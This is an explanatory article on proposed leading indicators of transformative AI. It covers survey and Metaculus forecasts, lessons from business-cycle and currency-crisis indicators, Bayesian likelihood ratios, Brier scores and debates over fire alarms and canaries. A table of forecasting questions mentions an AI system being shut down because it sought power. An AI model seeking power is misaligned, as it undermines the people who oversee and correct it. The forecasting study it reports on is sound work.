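# Leading Indicators of Transformative AI: Proposed Signals, Base Rates and Forecasting Track Records

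## What is being forecast, and what a leading indicator is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before an event and so helps predict it, as falling air pressure helps predict a storm. Researchers, governments and investors have proposed many leading indicators for transformative AI, including scores on tests of AI ability, the share of AI research done by AI systems, changes in how companies release their models, and ordinary economic statistics. Judging an indicator requires knowing which event it should precede, and forecasters often mean different events by "advanced AI".

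### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Besides the short definition above, the paper gives a longer one that any of three developments would satisfy. The first is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is AI that can do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The third is an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. Because the second condition concerns what AI can do, a system could meet it before the economy had changed. Karnofsky concedes that neither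 definition strictly implies the other.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. This resembles the definition in the founding charter of the AI company OpenAI. They note that it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". One alternative they list compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Another requires systems to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, which is much harder than matching typical ones.

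Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human experts in practically every field. But a US federal document about "super intelligence" may now concern any AI system, because on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In early December, some agencies were still saying "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

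AI could be transformative without being general, so the three terms don't necessarily describe successive stages. Karnofsky imagines systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests that the term "transformative AI" spread among scholars because it allows for large effects on society without human-level cognition. An indicator that tracks how human-like AI has become could miss such a transformation.

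### How the definition moves the date

The largest published survey of AI researchers shows how much the choice of target matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when the same would hold for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labor. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

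The survey's wording rules out slow adoption by employers as an explanation for the 69-year gap, since both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Both dates are therefore supposed to be about capability, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later one as requiring economic deployment as well. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to do every job, or very nearly.

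Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had thought about particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and whichever job they expected to be among the last to go. The 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, offers two more guesses. People may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or they may have assumed adoption despite being told not to. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky wrote more bluntly of a similar gap in the 2016 edition of the survey that the researchers surveyed "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions". Those respondents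 expected machines to do every task by about 2061 but to automate AI research, which is one of those tasks, only by about 2104.

Karnofsky's reading seems at least partly right, because the dates also shift when the target stays fixed. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point for all tasks 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. A date from such a survey therefore means little unless the question is reported with it.

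Sarma and colleagues report that the community forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The latest forecast is 14 years earlier than the AI researchers' forecast, but the two are not directly comparable, because Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI and the researchers gave their answers in 2023.

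### Capability, deployment and societal change

Even with an agreed definition, a signal may point to any of three events. Sarma and colleagues separate when a system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people build that capability into widely used products and work routines. The effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states begin to show later still. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first of these events and economists the last. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right.

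The gaps between the events can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. The number of electrified factories would have been a leading indicator of those gains, but a lagging indicator of the capability, because it could rise only after engineers had shown that electric motors worked.

The same is true of counts of AI users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. That figure came too late to help anyone predict that such a chatbot was possible, but it may well have come before measurable economic effects. Such fast adoption is also a reason to doubt that the old gaps between a technology's arrival and its economic effects will hold. Software spreads over the internet far faster than motors spread through factories, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently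 capable AI might help with its own deployment.

Which event matters depends on who is monitoring AI. A dangerous capability, say in hacking or biology, can do harm before many people have access to it, so a security agency that waited for adoption figures would be too late. A labor ministry has more time, because it can track adoption and respond as the technology spreads.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

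The terms "lead" and "lag" come from research on the business cycle, the alternation of expansions and recessions. In the late summer of 1937, as the US economy slid into a steep recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute, which statistics would best show when the slump was ending. Moore (1983) recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* that Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced an answer in six weeks. The institute published it in May 1938.

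Morgenthau could not have learned much from the record of past recessions alone, but that record illustrates two terms. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. A base rate is how often something happened within that set, and it serves as a starting probability. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) dated 20 American business cycles between 1855 and 1933. Three of the 20 contractions ended within a year, which gives a base rate of 15% for a recovery that quick. But the contractions lasted from 8 to 65 months, and the two economists concluded that past durations gave little help in judging when the next turn would come, so they needed measurements that moved with the current recession.

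For each recovery, they first fixed a reference date, the month around which the upturns in production, employment, prices, profits and other activities clustered. They then recorded how many months before or after that date each of 487 monthly or quarterly series had turned. They kept 71 series. Most of these had behaved the same way in at least two-thirds of the recoveries they covered, turning early, turning late, or turning within three months of the reference date.

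Moore later sorted a shorter list into the leading, coincident and lagging groups that economists still use. Leading series included share prices, new orders for durable goods and the average workweek in manufacturing. Industrial production and employment were roughly coincident, meaning they turned at about the same time as the economy. Consumer installment debt and bank rates on business loans lagged. According to AIER, an American economic research institute, leading indicators can forecast a turning point, coincident ones define it and lagging ones confirm it.

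Mitchell and Burns also described the perfect indicator. It would have a record of half a century or more. It would turn at a fixed interval, preferably six months, before every recovery, and make no erratic movements that could be mistaken for turns. Its swings would be large enough to recognize and would give some indication of the size of the coming change. It would be tied closely enough to general business to justify confidence that it would behave in future as it had in the past. No series they examined met all of these conditions. They recommended watching many series and called their list a "registering device" for people interpreting current conditions, rather than a forecasting machine.

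Lead time is the interval between a signal and its event. The institute had selected its indicators in 1950 from data up to 1938, and Moore checked them against the six business cycles from 1948 to 1975. At the peaks, where expansions gave way to recession, 89% of the observations in the leading group were early, compared with 80% in the older data. The order of events therefore remained reliable, but the lead time varied widely. The group's average lead ranged from 6 to 21 months before peaks and from 0 to 6 months before troughs. Leading series were also more prone than the others to false alarms, signals that no event followed.

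### Why a sharp shift is hard to anticipate

Mitchell and Burns had 20 business cycles to learn from. There has been no AI transformation, so nobody can check which candidate indicators turned early relative to past reference dates. There is also no agreed coincident indicator for identifying when the transformation has occurred. Forecasters often define transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, but this is a demanding threshold adopted by convention.

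Base rates are limited by the same shortage of cases. Karnofsky observes that two transitions of the relevant size have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300 or so. Two events in 10,000 years imply about a 2% chance per century. One event in 300 years implies about 33% per century, but that window was chosen to include the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky uses the history only to argue that such a transition is neither unprecedented nor impossible, and two cases can hardly support a stronger claim.

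The alternative is to find an underlying quantity that is already changing. Karnofsky compares this to heating water. Water doesn't bubble at 150°F, but someone who has watched it warm from 70°F and knows that it boils at 212°F can predict that it will boil. Similarly, the growth in COVID-19 cases in January 2020 suggested that hospitals would fill up while they were still quiet. In both examples, the observer knows roughly how the quantity relates to the event. Such an indicator is of limited use for AI because people disagree about how to measure progress and what level would be transformative. AI does not gain human abilities in the order that a child does. Computers played chess at a superhuman level in 1997 but still had trouble telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs in 2013. Karnofsky also describes one researcher calling a new result huge and another calling the same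 result minor.

A feedback loop could also shorten the warning time. If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI, better systems arrive sooner and can then do more of that work. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Sarma and colleagues set the threshold of concern much higher, at the automation of nearly all AI research and development.

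The loop would shorten lead times. Suppose a trend is five years short of some threshold at the present pace. Doubling the speed of research would cut that to two and a half years, and a tenfold increase would cut it to six months. A lead time that forecasters had estimated during the slower period would then be far too long, which is more dangerous than being too short.

Researchers are divided on whether this will happen. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely technological progress was to become more than ten times faster within five years, once AI did nearly all research, and the median answer was about an even chance. Yet the median respondent gave only a 20% probability to a dramatic acceleration within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 80% within thirty. Even a fast loop might still leave some warning of societal change, since factories, laws and habits could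 take years to adjust after the capability arrived.

A few companies hold much of the best evidence about the loop. Sarma and colleagues think the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the developers are the ones who can measure it. But a company that published its figures when others did not might help its competitors, alarm regulators or damage its reputation. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest common standards of measurement, set through an industry commitment or an arrangement that governments help to create. Without either, people outside the companies would have to infer the state of the research from indirect signs, which the RAND team expects to be far less reliable.

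## How to test whether a signal is informative

A signal is informative if it is more likely to appear when an event is coming than when it isn't. Forecasters tend to check only whether the signal would appear if the event were coming. For example, spending on data centers would probably be heavy if transformative AI were near, but it might also be heavy if investors had overestimated the technology. If heavy spending is about as likely in both cases, it provides little evidence about which one is true.

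### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a signal should make to a forecast. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone sees the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not coming.

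Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that transformative AI is near. Suppose a signal appears in 80% of the worlds where it is near and in 50% of the worlds where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 80/50, or 1.6, so seeing the signal raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.4, a probability of about 29%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 worlds, transformative AI is near in 20, and 16 of these show the signal. Of the other 80, 40 show it too. Transformative AI is therefore near in 16 of the 56 worlds with the signal, or about 29%.

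If only 10% of the worlds without the event show the signal, the likelihood ratio is 8, the odds rise to 2 to 1, and the probability is about 67%. The signal is far more useful than before only because it now rarely appears without the event, since its chance of preceding the event hasn't changed.

If seeing a signal would raise a forecast, not seeing it must lower the forecast at least slightly. The signal's absence lowers the probability from 20% to about 9% in the first case and to about 5% in the second.

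Nobody can measure either percentage for transformative AI, so both are judgments. Writing them down separately still helps people who disagree about a signal find out which percentage they disagree about.

### Signals that overlap

Forecasters often point to several signals at once. They can multiply the signals' likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent within each kind of world, so that seeing one does not make another more or less likely. Two such signals with a ratio of 8 each would have a combined ratio of 64, which would raise a 20% forecast to 94%.

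Two test scores from the same AI model are unlikely to meet that condition. If the developer trained the model with more computing power, both scores will probably rise, whether or not transformative AI is near. The forecaster should therefore calculate the second ratio only among worlds that show the first signal. Suppose the second signal appears in 90% of those worlds where the event is near and 60% of those where it isn't. The second ratio is then 1.5 instead of 8, the combined ratio is 12, and the forecast rises to 75%. If the second signal always accompanies the first, the forecast stays at 67%.

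### Hits and false alarms before currency crises

Economists can count hits and false alarms for currency crises, which happen fairly often. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) used data from 20 countries between 1970 and 1995 to propose a warning system based on monthly statistics such as exports and exchange rates. They counted a crisis when an index of currency depreciation and foreign reserve losses rose far above its average for that country.

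An indicator gave a signal when it crossed a threshold, such as export growth in the lowest tenth of the country's own record. The signal was good if a crisis came within the next 24 months, and otherwise it was a false alarm. Every month in every country therefore belongs in one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

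The hit rate is A/(A + C), the share of pre-crisis months that had a signal. The false alarm rate is B/(B + D), the share of quiet months that had one. Kaminsky and colleagues divided the false alarm rate by the hit rate to get the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. A useless indicator has a ratio of 1, and lower is better. For each indicator, they chose the threshold that made this ratio smallest.

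*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a Federal Reserve paper, reports the original results. The best indicator was the real exchange rate (the currency's inflation-adjusted value), measured against its trend. It scored 0.19, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 5. Exports scored 0.42. Imports scored 1.16, so their warning signal was slightly more common when no crisis was coming than when one was.

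These ratios are consistent with Bayes' rule. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) applied the same method to 87 currency crises in 25 countries. The chance that a crisis would follow within the window was about 27% overall (the base rate) and 62% after a signal from the real exchange rate. Bayes' rule gives 63% when applied to the base rate and this signal's noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22.

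Rarer events produce more false alarms for each hit. The sample had only 29 banking crises, and their base rate was about 10%. The real exchange rate was again the best indicator, with a ratio of 0.35, but a crisis followed only 24% of its signals. If banking crises had been as common as currency crises, the same ratio would have meant that a crisis followed about 51% of signals. When crises are rare enough, an indicator can be wrong most of the times it signals, even if it seldom signals in months with no crisis ahead. This is a serious problem for anyone watching for an event as rare as transformative AI.

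The noise-to-signal ratio also doesn't show how many crises an indicator misses altogether. In the original results, the real exchange rate gave at least one signal before 57% of crises, and exports did so before 85%. Edison explains that currencies had been overvalued for long periods before some crises, which produced many good signals, but had not been overvalued at all before others. A finance ministry mainly worried about missing a crisis might reasonably prefer exports, despite the extra false alarms.

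Lead time is hard to read from any of these figures, because a signal one month before a crisis counts the same as one 24 months before. Edison extended the system to more countries and indicators. It could show that Brazil was vulnerable, but not when the crisis would come. At least three indicators signaled in every month from September 1996 until the crisis of January 1999, but four had also signaled in May 1995, and no crisis came in the following 24 months.

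Edison also tried to reproduce the original results with newer data from the same source, the International Monetary Fund. The real exchange rate held up well, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22, but other findings did not. For example, the share of crises that real interest rates signaled fell from 89% to 37%. Kaminsky and colleagues had also set their thresholds using the same crises on which they scored the indicators, which tends to make any indicator look better than it is. Still, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* describes a 1999 test by Berg and Pattillo in which the system did better than random guessing. Edison concludes that the system is a useful diagnostic tool but gives many false alarms.

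### The yield curve

The yield curve has a better reputation than any of those indicators. It shows the interest rates on government bonds of different lengths. Lenders usually demand a higher rate for tying up their money for longer, so a ten-year bond normally yields more than a one-year or two-year bond. When it yields less, the curve is inverted. Long-term yields partly reflect what investors expect short-term rates to be, and central banks tend to cut rates when the economy weakens, so an inversion often means that investors expect a slowdown.

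The yield curve inverted, meaning that ten-year Treasury yields fell below one-year yields, before all ten American recessions from 1957 to 2020, with one clear false alarm in the mid-1960s. The recessions began roughly six months to two years after the inversions. Few economic indicators have such a good record, though at least one of the signals was correct by luck. The curve inverted in 2019 and a recession followed in early 2020, but bond investors can hardly have foreseen the pandemic that caused it.

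In July 2022 the ten-year yield fell below the two-year yield and stayed there until early September 2024, the longest such inversion on record. Many forecasters expected a recession, but the economy grew in every quarter of that period. Investors may have expected rate cuts because inflation was falling, rather than because output was about to fall. If so, the old link between the yield curve and recessions did not apply.

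This inversion was a false alarm if the window is two years from its start. Someone who had not fixed a window could keep waiting and count the next recession as a late success, whenever it came. Even this famous record contains few cases, so one failure changes it from ten successes in eleven inversions to ten in twelve.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the forecasts people make from signals, whereas likelihood ratios measure the signals themselves. The score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't, the score is (0.2² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.065. A perfect score is 0, saying 50% every time gives 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time gives 1.

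A forecaster's score means little without a baseline. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% will get a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks very good but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. A test of a signal should therefore compare forecasts made with it to forecasts made without it.

We can test both signals on the 100 imaginary worlds from earlier using the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who ignores the signals and says 20% in every world scores 0.16. One who uses the weaker signal, saying 29% when it appears and 9% when it doesn't, scores 0.151. Using the stronger signal gives a score of 0.091. The weaker signal barely improves the forecast, even though it appears beforehand in 80% of the worlds where the event happens.

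### Testing signals for an event that has never happened

The Brier score requires outcomes, and there are none for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would resolve within a few years and give forecasters a track record. Researchers could test signals the same way, for instance by checking whether growth in computing power predicts what AI systems can do a year later. These tests would cover only the early steps toward transformative AI, so a signal could predict every milestone correctly and still be a poor guide to whether the milestones lead to a transformed economy.

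Forecasters can also test a kind of signal on analogous events, such as earlier technological revolutions or sudden breaks in other fields. Research on financial crises suggests caution. Reinhart and colleagues found that the ranking of indicators for currency crises hardly changed when they added five countries to the original 20. The results carried over less well to banking crises. The ratio of a country's money supply to its foreign reserves ranked fourth among 15 indicators for currency crises but ninth for banking crises. Since an indicator's rank can fall that much between two kinds of financial crisis, testing AI signals on electrification requires a good deal of independent evidence that the two are analogous.

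Researchers can also ask people for conditional probabilities, or how likely they would consider the event if they saw the signal. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. They asked about human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000, rather than about transformative AI.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, mostly people who work on risks from AI, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then proposed events that would change it substantially, usually for three successive dates. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers, along with colleagues' guesses at the experts'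 views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered random subsets, so only four to six experts rated each question.

The raters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these answers the researchers calculated the value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from finding out the answer. In symbols, with U for extinction and c for the event in the question:

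value of information = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

P(U|c) is the probability of extinction if the event happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula multiplies the size of each possible change in belief by its probability, so an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen gets a low value. The researchers divided the result by the most a person could learn about U, which gives the share of the person's uncertainty that learning whether the event happens would remove, on average.

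For the earlier example with a prior of 20%, this measure gives about 6% for the signal with a ratio of 1.6 and about 38% for the signal with a ratio of 8. Most of the study's questions scored lower than the weaker signal. The table shows the average for questions that at least one group rated highly.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
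| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from such things as voting, travel, their money or the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on computing power is high, experts find AI very hard to align, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
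| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The experts cared more about capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a system's behavior reliably fits human intentions), while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. The experts also began with a much higher average probability of extinction, 16.8% compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%.

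The ranking is fragile because no difference between two questions' average scores was statistically significant, and some questions ranked near the top because of one person's answer. One superforecaster gave the 2030 question about AI restricting people's lives a 0.5% chance of resolving yes, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The others, on average, would not have changed their estimates.

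The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about what the same evidence would mean. If no capable and aligned AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of the risk by half. The superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, possibly because they would take it as a sign that no AI with general abilities existed. More data about AI would not settle such a disagreement unless the two groups also agreed on how to interpret it.

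Timing also limits how useful these questions are as early warnings. The experts expected questions about 2040 or later to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from very few people. It suggests that even the people most worried about AI do not expect to learn much soon.

The study also gives an example of overlapping signals. A "yes" on the question about a million deaths would, on its own, multiply the superforecasters' estimates by 23 on average. A "yes" on whether experts think pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be feasible and cheap would multiply them by 1.9, for a product of about 44. But answers to questions about combinations of events implied that both events together would multiply the risk by only 6.6, from 0.94% to 6.21%. Some of the gap comes from a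 later survey round and a different way of averaging, and some probably comes from overlap.

Still, the method seems better than picking questions by popularity. The superforecasters rated the study's 2030 questions as nine times more informative, on average, than some of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But all these figures describe how much forecasters expect to learn. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as the 2030 questions resolve, whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted, though this would not show whether they were right to change them.

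### Good milestones and spoiled signals

A milestone is a signal that AI either has or hasn't reached, such as passing a particular exam. A good milestone is clearly defined and easy to test, and it corresponds to an important advance in AI's abilities or its effect on society. It should also measure the ability of interest directly, and AI shouldn't be able to meet it through a trick or a fluke.

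Exams often measure ability only indirectly. The bar exam is a fair proxy for legal ability in people, because a person who passes it probably has many of the other skills that a lawyer needs. It was not a fair proxy in AI, since GPT-4 passed it in 2023 with the help of a vast amount of text in its training data, while still inventing facts and losing track of long pieces of work.

Any milestone defined as the first time AI does something can be met by a fluke. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of odd prose and poetry by a computer program called Racter. It attracted attention mainly because a computer had written it. Anyone using the first published book by a machine as a signal would have seen it decades before programs could write a coherent story.

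Real work that people pay for is harder to fake, but it changes as AI improves. Suppose the milestone is that AI can fix half of the reported bugs in open-source software. Once AI can fix the easy bugs, programmers will use it to do so, leaving mostly hard ones. The success rate could then stay flat while the systems get much better. Freezing the list of bugs would solve this, but the solutions might later end up in training data.

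Vague wording makes a signal less informative because it lets people decide afterwards whether the signal has appeared. McCaslin and colleagues replaced the idea of AI disempowering people with explicit thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. But a more precise signal can miss the original point. One interviewee proposed the arrival of advanced AI that makes plans and is strategically aware. In the finished version, the main test was whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith would say he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. That is easy to check, but it depends heavily on one man's judgment.

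Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. For a signal, this happens because false alarms become more common. Suppose that high scores on a test, like the strong signal described earlier, appear in 80% of worlds where transformative AI is near and 10% of other worlds. If developers then train their models for the test, and high scores come to appear in 50% of the other worlds, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.6. A high score then justifies a forecast of 29% instead of 67%. Sarma and colleagues list this kind of optimization among the reasons AI benchmarks degrade, and recommend keeping some test questions under strict access controls.

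Choosing signals after the fact can make useless ones look good. If 20 worthless indicators are independent and each has a 5% chance of fitting past events, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fit. Analysts who use the yield curve have a smaller version of this freedom, because they can choose among several pairs of bonds whose yields invert on slightly different dates. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down the signal, its threshold and its window before looking at the data that will test it. Moore's later check on the business-cycle indicators was convincing because his colleagues had chosen them years before the recessions on which he tested them.

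Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. To use the first signal as a test, someone would have to specify the projects and the required success rate. The second would be harder to use, because half of AI research could mean half of the working hours, tasks or results.

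## Published lists of signals and how they have fared

Even a precise signal is of limited use if people disagree about what it means. Several authors have published lists of signs that advanced AI is near, but one influential essay argues that no sign will persuade everyone in time.

### The fire-alarm debate

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires as smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had behaved as they did alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups, but someone did in only three of eight. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

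Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm while checking how others react, so each sees only other people trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is usually weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky predicts that there will be plenty of signs that AGI is approaching but no equivalent of a fire alarm, and that nothing short of AGI itself will make people agree that it is ten, five or two years away.

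One of his reasons is that technologies can look distant even to the people about to build them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw one in 1942. People outside the leading project know even less. Both cases were chosen because the experts were wrong, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

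His other main reason is that the first impressive things AI does will tend to be those that turn out to be easier than they looked. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the natural conclusion was that chess took less general intelligence than people had believed. A skeptic can respond this way to any achievement. In terms of Bayes' rule, the skeptic is arguing that the achievement was also likely in a world where AGI is far away, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1.

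Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, doubts that the lack of an alarm matters so much. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she points out that real fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unresponsive actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways, by waking people up, giving a cautious person something objective to point to, and carrying the authority of whoever installed them. Each of these effects can be stronger or weaker.

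Grace argues that people usually come to take a risk seriously through "accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", with a few risking embarrassment early. Concern about the ozone hole and nuclear weapons grew without any single decisive moment. Grace agrees that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious than they should be, and she isn't sure the usual process is good enough for AI. One reader replied that the world's response to COVID-19 showed how badly that process can go.

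The events of 2026 partly test Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a flood of papers showed AI meeting fundamental challenges faster and faster while skeptics still objected that no AI was writing computer science papers. Something like that flood has arrived, and the objection no longer holds. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), a running log of AI achievements, reports that OpenAI had published more than 700 mathematical proofs by October 2026. That month OpenAI also announced that an internal model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some computing problems are. Experts had widely believed the conjecture for about 30 years.

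The disproof did not work as a fire alarm. OpenAI arranged for the people who first proposed the hypothesis to help shepherd the result, and it funded a conference on the implications. That is a sensible way to treat a major theorem, and it requires no opinion about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky also seems right that insiders would know more than everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that the company had unpublished discoveries in many fields.

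Yudkowsky's prediction that people would stay in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end has held up less well. The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved almost four decades earlier between 2020 and early 2026, without any single event that everyone accepted as decisive. Some precautions also came without an alarm. Thompson notes that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it said it had deliberately limited the abilities that most directly speed up AI development. This is closer to Grace's picture. But neither Grace nor Yudkowsky was counting on an alarm, so its absence does little to show which of them was right, and it is too early to know whether gradual precautions will be enough.

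### Canaries

Miners used to take canaries underground because bad air would affect the birds before it affected people. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist skeptical of the more alarming claims about AI, proposed some canaries for AGI in a 2020 magazine article. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post on the piece, lists four:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems
- fully self-driving cars
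- AI doctors
- limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation

Etzioni thought the full Turing test would come too late to be a warning. He expected that once a canary collapsed, there would still be plenty of time to design ways of switching AI off.

Etzioni chose the items on his list by his own judgment of which problems were hard, and they have little in common. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes the conversational canary as a system that can answer complex queries. AI systems met that description some time ago. A narrower version used Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence"* warned that such a rigid format would be easier to game than a conversation with an expert examiner.

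Self-driving cars and AI doctors, by contrast, could arrive long after the abilities they are supposed to indicate, because both need the approval of regulators and the trust of customers.

The canary about learning problems is the most useful of the four because it concerns how AI might improve itself, and it may be close to being triggered. Thompson describes an October 2026 system from Sakana AI and UC Berkeley in which one model attempts tasks, improves its way of working, judges the results and trains on its best attempts. After two rounds, outside judges preferred its work on research tasks to the original model's in 69.9% of comparisons. People still designed the procedure, and it is unclear from Etzioni's short description whether that disqualifies the system.

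In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) tried to replace individual judgment with a three-step method. Experts first name the milestones on the way to some event. They then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. Finally, they identify as "canaries" the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the only path to something important.

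For an example, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields had named the main limitations of machine learning. The event was AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The two authors drew the arrows themselves, so the graph illustrates the method and is not an expert consensus. They found three candidates:

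- representations that separate the elements of an input, so that the system can recombine them
- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, reuse it and revise it
- the ability to posit things that cannot be seen directly, such as another person's intentions

In the graph, mathematical reasoning depends on the first of these canaries, but it gave no usable warning. AI systems have since become very good at mathematics, yet nobody announced beforehand that they had acquired the right kind of representations. They may have acquired them without anyone having a test that would show it, or the graph may have been wrong and mathematical reasoning didn't require them.

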